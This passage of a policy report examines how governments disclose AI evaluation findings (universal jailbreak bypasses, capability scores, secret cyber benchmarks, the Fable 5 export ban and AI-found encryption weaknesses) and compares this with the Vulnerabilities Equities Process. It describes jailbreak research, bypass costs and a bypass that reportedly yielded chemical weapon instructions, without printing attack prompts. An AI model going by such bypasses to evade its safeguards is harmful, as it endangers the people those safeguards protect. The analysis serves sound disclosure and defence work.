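Real attackers will probably have less success than this, because a developer can notice someone making a hundred suspicious requests and close the account. Anthropic also expects anything the model reveals to be too vague to help. But calling a bypass "fixed" is a weaker claim than calling a software flaw fixed.

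This is partly due to how models learn. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a model learns the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests from examples, and no set of examples covers everything someone might type. Developers can sharpen the boundary, but people can always look for gaps. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) write in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that a proper repair may mean retraining the model, changing its design or redefining what it is for. CSET concluded that disclosures should go to users as well as vendors, because users have to make up for whatever the vendor cannot repair. That is a good reason to tell partner governments, which are large users of these models.

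FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads, is more optimistic about repairs. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes an automated search for universal bypasses, which it defines as those that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as cyber-attacks. In July 2026, an attacker using FAR.AI's tools could have found a bypass that covered every subject tested for $58 in Grok 4.5 and for under $300 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Every weakness it found belonged to a known class that other developers already defend against.

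So developers can make bypasses much more expensive, even if they can't rule them out. A price of $14,000 may deter a criminal, but it is trivial for an intelligence service. Skilled testers can also be very fast. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal bypass for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported a defence that withstood more than 1,700 hours of attack without a universal bypass being found. A government that keeps a bypass secret should probably assume that a rival government can find the same one or another that works equally well.

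*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can fix a bypass centrally once a model is open-weight. The developer can publish a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can still use it.

### One trick, several models

A bypass can also work on models from several developers. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They found that organisations receiving a report do not pass it on by default, so a researcher who finds a flaw affecting five developers has to notify all five. They built a tool that sends one report to several recipients.

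Software has a similar problem when many products contain the same faulty component, but a vendor can check whether its product contains that component. An AI developer often has to try a bypass to learn whether it works on its own model, and it cannot do that until someone describes the bypass. A bypass that works on one model may also not work on another. FAR.AI found hundreds of bypasses for the two weakest models it tested and none for the two strongest, using the same tools under the same conditions.

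A report to the developer may therefore not be enough for partner states. Suppose the American AI centre finds a bypass in an American model and tells only its developer. A French company's model may have the same weakness, and French hospitals may use it. If a Chinese model has it too, an American intelligence agency may see a reason to keep quiet. Telling the French company would protect the hospitals but might also alert Chinese developers to the bypass.

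### Failures that come as percentages

The hospital program either lets Ana in or it doesn't, but a model may refuse a request on Monday and grant it on Tuesday. Cattell and colleagues argue that machine-learning systems have no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state, and that a single failure proves little because everyone expects such systems to make mistakes. In their example, a report that a spam filter missed one e-mail is nearly useless, but a report of an easy way to get any e-mail past it is valuable.

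Maple and colleagues measured the effect of known bypasses on eight open-weight models. They gave the models 264 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of harm, first directly and then with a bypass applied. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent.

The models varied widely around this average. The three smaller models got worse by about 21 percentage points, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. One possible explanation is that these models had learned to recognise the style of a bypass and refused any request that used it. The scoring was also imperfect, since the automated judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. Maple and colleagues therefore withheld each model's results for each kind of harm until they could attach reliable margins of error. An AI institute could likewise withhold a finding because it doubts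 the accuracy of its own measurement, rather than for strategic reasons.

Negative results are even harder to interpret. Suppose the American centre tells Canada that a model failed to break into the hospital program in all ten attempts. A model that succeeds 26 per cent of the time would still fail ten times in a row about once in twenty, because 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. Canada therefore has only weak evidence that the model is safe. It also needs to know what tools the model had and how long it could work. A government could truthfully tell its allies "we found no dangerous capability" and leave them worse informed than before.

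### Warnings without a patch

When a model is good at breaking into networks, no quick patch can protect the networks' owners, but a warning can still help them. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposed a clearing house, loosely modelled on vulnerability disclosure, that would receive evidence of dangerous capabilities and pass it to people who could prepare before the public heard. Governments could assess the likely effects, protect weak points and adjust policy. Developers could restrict access, and the companies that rent out computing power could tighten their security.

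In one of the proposal's examples, testers discover before release that a model is skilled at cyber-attacks, and the US government and developers use that skill to defend critical infrastructure. In another, improvements to an open-source biological design tool make it more useful for designing pathogens, and governments track its progress while they develop countermeasures. The proposal's recipients are American agencies and private companies. Canada could take many of the same precautions if it received the findings. It could, for example, press hospitals to install overdue patches or take old scanners off the network.

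Such a warning loses its value quickly. Because leading open models trail closed ones by only a few months, a capability that testers measure in a closed model will probably appear in a model anyone can download about half a year later. Under the VEP, the board reconsiders a withheld flaw after a year. By then, a warning about a capability would be almost useless, even if every official had acted in good faith.

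Anthropic built this sort of decay into the draft severity scale for cyber bypasses that it published in July 2026. The scale scores how much a bypass adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. One example is a hypothetical bypass that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the bypass would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same bypass scores zero, even though nobody has repaired the model.

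### Tests that testers keep to themselves

A tester may withhold a test to stop attackers from copying the method, or to stop developers from training their models to pass the test without making them safer. Maple and colleagues withheld their attack prompts and code for both reasons. They treated every decision to publish as irreversible, but they kept the full evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers to inspect under controlled conditions.

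A state could share a test with a partner state's AI institute on similar terms without publishing it, so these reasons justify much less secrecy towards partner institutes than towards the public.

A less innocent reason to withhold the testers' method is that an intelligence service could use it. In Arvenia, the method raised the model's success rate from one in ten to seven in ten. An intelligence service with this method could get seven times as many successful break-ins from a model that its rivals can also buy. The advantage would last until the rivals worked out something similar, and it might carry over to the next model. Of the findings about the model itself, the method is probably the one that most resembles a stockpiled exploit. It may also be the easiest to withhold unnoticed, because an institute can publish the score without the method.

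### What the charter would and would not cover

The VEP charter's definitions exclude most of these findings from review. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Equities Process* describes the life of a flaw as a set of possible states, based on factors such as whether the vendor knows, whether a fix exists and whether attacks have begun. The flaw remains useful to an attacker in the 24 states where users have not yet installed a fix. It qualifies for the VEP in only two of them, because the process covers only flaws unknown to both the vendor and the public.

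A software flaw that a government finds with its model fits these definitions easily. The relevant vendor is the firm that makes the hospital program, so the flaw stays eligible even if the model's developer has seen it. For a bypass, however, the vendor is the model's developer, so once the American AI centre reports the bypass to the developer, it counts as publicly known under the charter and the board has nothing to decide.

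That makes sense for ordinary software, where telling the vendor normally leads to a patch that protects Canada and everyone else. It makes less sense for a bypass that the developer can only partly fix, or one that also works on a competitor's model. Canada might then remain exposed without knowing it, even after the American government had done everything the VEP could require.

It is also unclear when a vendor counts as "aware". Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Barton-Cooper e-mailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal bypass that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. On a literal reading, a vendor might count as aware of a report that nobody there had opened.

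An intelligence agency might find a bypass and tell nobody. The charter defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system or its components, and its examples include internal controls. A model's safeguards are a sort of internal control, so the bypass could qualify. But the charter also excludes the misuse of a device's available features to make it operate in a non-standard way, and an agency could argue that a cleverly worded request is such a misuse.

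Many AI companies take a similar view of what belongs in a security report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Of these vendors, 36 per cent had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18 per cent addressed AI security explicitly. Jailbreaks were in scope in 27 per cent of cases, compared with 90 per cent for model extraction, in which an outsider copies a model by querying it.

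The exclusion seems to fit best when a model has no safeguard against a request and answers it. It fits a bypass poorly, because a bypass defeats a control that the developer added on purpose. Still, an agency that wanted to avoid a review could make a respectable argument that the exclusion applies, and nobody outside the government would hear it.

A capability measurement falls outside the charter because the model is working as its developer intended, or better, and has no weakness to report. A test or method is not a weakness either. Whether to share such findings with Canada therefore depends on ordinary rules about classified and confidential information, with no default in favour of disclosure.

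A mathematical weakness is eligible in principle, and under the charter, weaknesses in NSA-approved cryptography go to the NSA, which submits them to the process. But an encryption method has no single vendor, since thousands of companies build it into their products, often from a standard that NIST published. If NIST counted as the vendor, the flaw would become "publicly known" as soon as one part of the US government told another. The board would presumably reject that reading, but the definition was clearly written for products.

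### In favour of the comparison

If the charter covers so few of these findings, the case for using the VEP as a precedent must depend on similar incentives, three of which are strong.

All five kinds of finding are dual-use. The method that helps Arvenia's institute measure a danger would also help Arvenia's spies. Anthropic has already borrowed the VEP's reasoning for its own product, quoting the charter's statement that disclosure is clearly right in the vast majority of cases when it explained why Fable 5 may find software flaws that other models can also find.

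Secrecy is also valuable in both settings because disclosure lets others respond. A vendor can close a software flaw it knows about, an AI developer can make a known bypass less reliable, and a hospital that hears about a new capability can prepare for it.

The bodies that make the findings also have mixed missions, and some proposals would mix them further. CNAS recommends that the American AI centre and the NSA run a standing process for bypasses. They would take in reports, reproduce each bypass, try it on other models, judge its severity, coordinate information-sharing across the US government and authorise public disclosure. There is a good case for the proposal, since the government handled the Fable 5 bypass without any settled procedure. But it would again involve the NSA in deciding who learns of a weakness that the NSA might want to use. It also has no step for warning allies after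 other American agencies have been told but before public disclosure.

### Against the comparison

A capability score is much less useful to a spy than an exploit. If the CIA knows that a model breaks into the hospital program seven times in ten, it still has to get the model, run it and find the way in. In the decision model's terms, the score alone has a small V. The agency's advantage comes from having a better model, or better methods, than its target. Hiding the score protects that advantage only indirectly, by giving the target less reason to catch up quickly.

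Bypasses are often of little use to a government, too. The American centre already receives models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so it doesn't need to bypass them. A bypass becomes valuable when it works on somebody else's system. If the rival's military clinics used an AI assistant to look up patients, a bypass that made it reveal officers' records would effectively be an exploit.

The US government responded to the Fable 5 bypass by cutting off access to the model within days. This didn't look like hoarding, because it made public that something was wrong. Whether the danger justified the cutoff is disputed. Anthropic found that weaker models, including another developer's open-weight model, could identify the same flaws. The controls treated allied nationals as outsiders, but they restricted access to a model rather than concealing a finding in order to exploit it.

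Another difference is that an agency can keep a software flaw from the vendor for years, whereas a developer that hands over its model for testing usually learns the result, unless the test is secret, as the NSA's classified cyber benchmark is. A developer that learns the result can publish it. According to CNAS, Fable 5's documentation disclosed that the British institute had found a bypass for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Any government could read this, but the documentation did not explain how the bypass worked.

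Contracts may explain much of the remaining silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic reward outsiders for finding bypasses related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but require non-disclosure agreements with no end date. Anthropic's agreement covers even bypasses it has since fixed. Such terms may prevent a researcher from warning a government or another developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber bypasses in Fable 5 requires no such agreement and lets researchers tell other affected developers.

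These terms bind private researchers, and a government may have negotiated better ones. Still, they show that indefinite silence, which looks suspicious in an intelligence agency, can come from a company's standard paperwork. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant bypasses and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. It made these promises in a passage about working with the US government, without specifying whether American officials may pass the information to allies.

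A developer can waive confidentiality, however, so a partner state can ask for a waiver. Suppose Canada asked Anthropic to let the American centre share a finding about one of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic agreed. If the centre still refused, the contract would no longer explain the refusal.

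## The US move to classified AI evaluation in 2026

On 1 May 2026 the American AI centre, then called CAISI, published an evaluation of a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. By mid-June President Trump had ordered a classified test of AI models' hacking skills and told the director of the NSA to decide which models it singles out. Officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models, and the government had barred all foreign nationals from two American models because of a safeguard bypass. That summer, it was harder for allies to read American findings or test American models themselves than they might have expected in May.

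Secret testing was not new. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced the agreements of 5 May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, put the number of evaluations CAISI had completed at more than 40, some of them on models that nobody had yet released. The agreements provided for work in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies could take part. Six days later Courtney Rozen of Reuters found that the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website. The link led to an error page and later to the centre's own site. (This hid very little, since the text is on NIST's website, and a clerical tidy-up would explain it as well as secrecy would.)

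### The machinery of the order

President Trump ordered the classified test on 2 June, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409. It gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA) 60 days to set up two things. The order lists the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only as a body to consult.

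The three departments had to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, to measure how good a model is at cyber operations. They also had to set a threshold score above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others, none of whom has a veto.

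They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. That release may come well before the public one. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the period was reportedly 90 days in an earlier draft.

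Suppose an American developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 31 March 2027 and to put it on sale in May. It can hand the model to the government on 1 March. The NSA runs the benchmark, finds that the model breaks into programs like the hospital one in 70% of attempts, and designates it a covered model. The order also directs CISA to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, use covered models where appropriate, so a hospital in Montana might be using the model to check its own software in April. A hospital across the border in Saskatchewan isn't included in the arrangement and can buy the model only in May, when attackers can buy it too.

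How voluntary the process is depends on the stage. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, and quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complaining that the agency applies the label with a benchmark "you can't see or contest". The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses softer language, describing a process against which industry "may assess" its models. The NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model that a developer refused to supply, but it could test the model after release without permission. The order attaches no penalty to the label and states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing.

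The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this leaves gaps. Major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the danger.

### Who may see an assessment

The order's only provision on sharing assessments is that the departments are to share them with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order mentions no foreign government, alliance or partner institute, and its purpose clause promises an "America First" cyber-security effort.

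The phrase also leaves open who judges what is appropriate. In a letter of 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026), Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, interpreted the order as giving that decision to the NSA's director. His reading is possible because the next sentence of the order gives "such a determination" to the director, but those words more naturally refer to the threshold. If Budd is right, the head of an agency that conducts cyber-espionage decides alone who learns how well a model can do it. The order does not subject assessments to any of the VEP's checks, such as an interagency board, a default in favour of disclosure or a yearly review.

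The NSA is also a customer. On 5 June the president signed another memorandum, NSPM-11, which according to the Congressional Research Service directs the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic's engineers help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. An agency that uses a model this way could lose an advantage if others learn exactly what the model can do and prepare for it.

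Although the order leaves allies out, it doesn't forbid agencies from sharing findings with them. Its last section preserves agencies' existing legal authority, so the NSA can presumably send an assessment to GCHQ as it would any other secret, marked for release to the Five Eyes. "Researchers" need not mean Americans, and an allied institute might even qualify as a trusted partner, a term the order never defines. But someone would have to decide to include allies in each of these ways. The order also makes early access subject to nondisclosure requirements that protect the developer, so the NSA might need the developer's consent as well.

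A partner state can't read the rules for early access either. The Next Web reported that the administration finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The benchmark and the threshold are classified, but the framework is not. The White House still declined to publish it, and an official explained that being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast" it to everyone. By the government's own account, the framework contains nothing that classification needs to protect. Officials were still discussing next steps with companies, so they may have wanted to finish bargaining before outsiders joined in. That would be an ordinary reason to withhold the framework, but it would no longer apply once the talks ended.

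### CAISI stops publishing

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, the instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. Officials also disagreed over who should do the work, and some thought the order gave a new group tasks that CAISI was already doing. Journalists relied on unnamed sources for all of this, and no text of the instruction is public.

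The pause covered publication. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies, and nothing in the reports suggests that anyone told it to stop talking to the British. Their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out a month later.

Budd's letter, the first objection from Congress to become widely known, was friendly. He praised the NSA's "world-class" expertise, wanted it and CAISI to work together, and asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on Chinese models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe ones. He did not mention allies, but they also have a stake in publication, because a public report reaches Canada and Kenya on the same day without any official having to put them on a distribution list.

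Little has come out since June besides the Kimi K3 assessment and the draft testing guide in November, the month in which the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing research. The government published its assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, itself, but CAISI's opinion of one leading American model became public only through the developer, without the data. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that CAISI had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Two cases are a small sample, but if the pattern continues, it will look more like a policy about whose models the government criticises than one about which findings are dangerous.

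The reported reason for the pause has also become less convincing. Officials tied the pause to implementing the order, but the order's last deadline for setting up the tests passed on 1 August. The tests are still being applied, which could count as implementation on a generous reading. Even so, a protective delay should come with some indication of when it will end, and nobody has given one publicly.

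The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, does not obviously change this. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors may well produce more findings, but hiring them does not give the public or an ally access to those findings.

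### What a secret test protects

There is a decent case for keeping the benchmark secret. Attackers could copy a published test, and developers could train their models to pass it. Developers could also keep a model just below a public threshold, for example by aiming for 59 tasks if the NSA announced that a model became covered when it solved 60 out of 100. Secrecy would also let the NSA draw on its knowledge of real intrusions and build tasks on techniques it would never show to anyone else. A university could not write those tasks, and CAISI probably could not either.

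These arguments justify keeping the questions and the pass mark secret, but they are much weaker for the results. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from disclose.io, a project that promotes the safe reporting of security flaws, draws a comparison with Britain. The British institute published its finding that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of its expert-level cyber tasks. Nobody could carry out an attack with that figure alone. It might help a criminal choose between models, but criminals can try the models themselves. Sending the figure privately to a partner institute would give away even less.

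A secret result is also harder to correct. A mistake in the NSA's benchmark could lead the agency to flag a harmless model or clear a dangerous one. Outside researchers would normally catch some of these errors, but here even the developer may not learn the score.

NIST, which is not an intelligence agency, has also left AI test findings unpublished. In October 2024 it helped run an exercise at a security conference in Virginia, where a few dozen researchers spent two days attacking AI systems, including Meta's Llama and a tool for making video avatars. Wired reported in August 2025 that they had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, such as by leaking personal data or producing misinformation. NIST wrote a report on the exercise but never published it. People familiar with the matter told Wired that the report was one of several AI documents NIST held back for fear of clashing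 with the incoming Trump administration.

Nobody appears to have wanted to use those 139 techniques for spying. To the Canadian government, however, the unpublished 2024 report would look the same as a classified assessment from 2026, since in both cases American officials tested something and released nothing. The public learned of the political explanation for withholding the 2024 report because insiders talked to a reporter about ten months later. The 2026 halt may also have a political explanation behind the security one, as reports of a dispute over jurisdiction suggest.

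### Does a flaw in the clearinghouse reach the VEP?

The order treats flaws that models find separately from assessments of the models. It required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days, and the White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department run it.

If an American bank uses an AI model to scan the software on its network and finds 400 apparent flaws, it can send them to Gold Eagle, which checks which ones are real, removes those that other participants have already reported, and works out which need fixing first. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, Gold Eagle then discloses flaws through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used for coordinated disclosure. This partly answers a complaint *Policy Pulse* made in June that the order set out how to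 measure models' hacking skills but not how the flaws the models found would reach defenders.

Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists questions the launch announcement left open, including how long only participants would have access to findings, whether all flaws would go to the same people in the same way, and whether a software company could warn customers outside the programme. The White House credited American critical infrastructure companies and open-source partners with building the system, and named no foreign government among them. A Canadian hospital, for example, would benefit once a patch became public, but until then it would depend on its suppliers, who might not be free to tell it about the flaw.

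Neither the order nor the launch announcement mentions the VEP, so readers have to infer from the 2017 charter which flaws should go to the review board.

The bank's 400 flaws probably never reach the board, because the charter exempts outsiders' reports meant for quick disclosure and flaws the vendor already knows about.

The answer changes if the government finds the flaw itself. Under the order, the clearinghouse's task is to discover flaws as well as collect them. If an NSA analyst scanning for Gold Eagle finds the user-name trick, it is new, the vendor doesn't know about it, and no outsider reported it. On a plain reading, the NSA must submit it to the board, which could take weeks if another agency objects. That delay would conflict with the programme's main purpose, which is speed. Officials may have agreed in advance to send the vendor anything Gold Eagle finds, but no public document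 confirms this. Such an agreement would be sensible, and it would be a large change to the VEP.

The difficult case is a flaw that the bank reports, the vendor doesn't yet know about, and someone at the NSA wants to keep secret. If officials held the report back, the flaw would no longer be headed for quick disclosure, so the exemption should lapse and the board should decide. That safeguard works only if someone notices the delay. Even if officials pass the report on promptly, the charter doesn't stop an agency from using the flaw in the weeks before hospitals install the patch, because the board does not review flaws that vendors know about. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done either. It has a good reason not to, since companies would stop reporting flaws to a clearinghouse they suspected of supplying them for use in attacks.

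In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Katie Moussouris warns of a simpler danger, that a central store of unpatched flaws is a "jackpot" for any thief who gets in. The government's record with EternalBlue gives little confidence that it could keep such a store secure. She also observes that Gold Eagle can remove duplicates only among its own participants, while everyone else, including foreign intelligence services, will go on scanning the same software.

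### The ban on foreign users

On Friday 12 June, ten days after the order, the government acted without the new framework and imposed export controls that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. American law can treat letting a foreigner in the United States use a controlled technology as an export, so the ban applied by nationality rather than location. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that it covered citizens of allied states and Anthropic's foreign employees.

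Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS that the directive began with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who told White House officials that day about the bypass his researchers had found. The president agreed that it was a security risk, and the directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 in the afternoon. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the concern. Officials had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass, which Anthropic said amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws.

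If that account is right, the government acted on a finding without properly showing it to Anthropic, the only party that could fix the fault. The gap was short because Anthropic had already seen a report that it believed was the source of the finding. Still, the case is an odd exception, since developers generally learn what testers have found in their models.

The British institute had been more open. On 9 June Xander Davies, who leads its red team, announced on X that the institute had made substantial progress towards a universal bypass of Fable 5. The Stack noted that it was unclear whether this had contributed to the ban. If it did, Britain lost its access partly because a British tester spoke openly, and other institutes would conclude that they should not announce what they find.

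The directive made no exception for allies. Chatham House reports that the European Union was offered access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* describes Britain and the EU lobbying for exemptions. Washington was reportedly unwilling to grant the British request, and its talks with the EU about a "trusted partner" scheme had produced no commitments. According to SC Media UK, the start-up Legion went to court because its developers in Canada had lost access. The words "any foreign national" would also have covered the British institute's testers, whatever their security clearances.

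The controls lasted 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the decision on the models' "diversion risks", meaning the chance that they would end up in the wrong hands, according to the withdrawal notice quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Lutnick also wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Only the first of these reasons sounds like export control. CAISI's reported verdict doesn't explain much either, because if the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, it is hard to see what the ban was for.

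Alarm explains the government's actions better than strategy does, though the NSA's reported use of Mythos makes a strategic motive conceivable. Officials acted within hours on a rival company's warning, chose a measure that also cut off Americans' access to the models, and backed down before the end of the month. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal told PBS that many of the security experts who had seen the Amazon report thought the government had overreacted. Dozens of researchers and technology workers signed an open letter against the ban.

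Allied governments still had to plan for it to happen again. SC Media UK reports that later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands began to describe access to the best models as critical infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. A University of Surrey analysis recommended that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts that an export order can override overnight.

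Britain then lost early access to a model without any reported order from Washington. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had declined to give the model to the British institute for testing before release, although similar American bodies had received it. Like a country with no institute, Britain would learn what the American testers had found in Mythos 5.1 before release only if they or Anthropic decided to share it.

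## The encryption weaknesses of 2026 and which governments were told

The closest real test of the comparison began when Anthropic and OpenAI separately tested how well unreleased models could break codes. Each company found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so no single firm can patch them. These are evaluation findings, although they came from companies rather than an AI institute. The US government learned of them early and had a say in what everyone else would be told.

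### What a weakness in the mathematics means

A mathematical weakness rarely makes encrypted data readable immediately. Suppose a hospital protects its scans with a hypothetical cipher that takes 2¹²⁰ steps to break by the best known method, and a model discovers a method that takes 2⁹⁰. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 42 billion years with the old method and about 39 years with the new one. Cryptographers would call the cipher broken. A criminal still couldn't read the scans, but a government with forty such machines could do it within a year.

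The real weaknesses may be roughly of this kind. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported for Axios that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, Britain's cyber-defence body, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. He told journalists it would remain "the domain of national security" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). If he is right, intelligence agencies are best able to use the discovery, and one of them is helping to decide who learns the details.

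Post-quantum cryptography, a family of newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers, already offers a remedy, because its mathematics does not share these weaknesses. But the old methods are built into so many products that replacing them takes years. An American executive order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

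New encryption also can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. If Canadian hospitals start and finish replacing their encryption five months late, an eavesdropper gets five more months of patients' scans that the new encryption can't protect.

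### Who knew, and when

Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping their exact discovery dates secret, so any account of the early months has to rely on journalists' unnamed sources. Much of the detail is in a Reuters story, which Geo News republished as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew, as far as is public |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | By VandeHei's account, private talks began between the administration and the leading AI companies. At least Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI of unexpectedly fast progress | The companies, the NSA and CAISI, though nobody has published the date of each report |
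| October | Anthropic put such research on hold, according to Geo News | No known additions |
| November | Google's research came almost to a standstill, also according to Geo News | No known additions |
| 2 December | The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director published a warning | The public learned that weaknesses existed |
| 3 December | Britain's NCSC confirmed the discovery, as Martin reported | Britain, which had learned of it at some unknown earlier point |
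| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found the weaknesses | The public learned who the finders were, but not which methods are weak |

On 2 December the three American bodies wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. In an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), Edoardo Persichetti, who has researched mathematical cryptography, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

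Eight technology companies backed the advice the same day. One was Cloudflare, whose services sit in front of a large share of the world's websites. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the company had been briefed and could not yet give all the details (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). A private American company may therefore have known about the discovery before some allied governments. That would make sense if the aim was to fix the weaknesses, since Cloudflare, unlike most governments, can change the encryption on millions of websites.

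NIST said surprisingly little, even though it sets the civilian encryption standards that much of the world uses and its own AI centre, CAISI, was among the bodies the companies had told. A foreign government without contacts at the NSA would naturally turn to NIST for an explanation. Soghoian (2026), an independent security expert, notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that in its one statement, posted late on 3 December, NIST named no methods and did not seem to address the private disclosures. It expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised an earlier retirement date for the old ones. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details have had to promise secrecy.

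Everyone else had to guess which methods were weak. Experts tried to infer them from the NSA's guidance, which tells operators to remove several methods without calling any of them broken. Foreign intelligence services can study the same guidance, so even a warning this vague reveals something. The warning also frightened people, and the price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Soghoian worries that organisations will change their encryption so hastily that they knock important systems offline. Rob Joyce, who defended the VEP for the White House in 2017, urged calm and described the matter as a strategic priority, not an emergency.

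### What Britain learned

Whitehouse said that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) identifies that partner as the NSA. Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to a paper on post-quantum methods that Anthropic had published three days earlier. He would not name the affected methods or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He said that questions about who had made the discovery, and why its details were secret, were "for NSA". This is consistent with originator control, under which Britain could confirm that the secret existed but the agency that supplied it would decide what else to disclose.

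His remarks do not establish when the briefing took place. When the NSA warned the public, it had known about the weaknesses for five months if the companies first reported them at the beginning of July, or about ten weeks if they first reported them in late September. Britain could have been told at any point in that period, including its last day.

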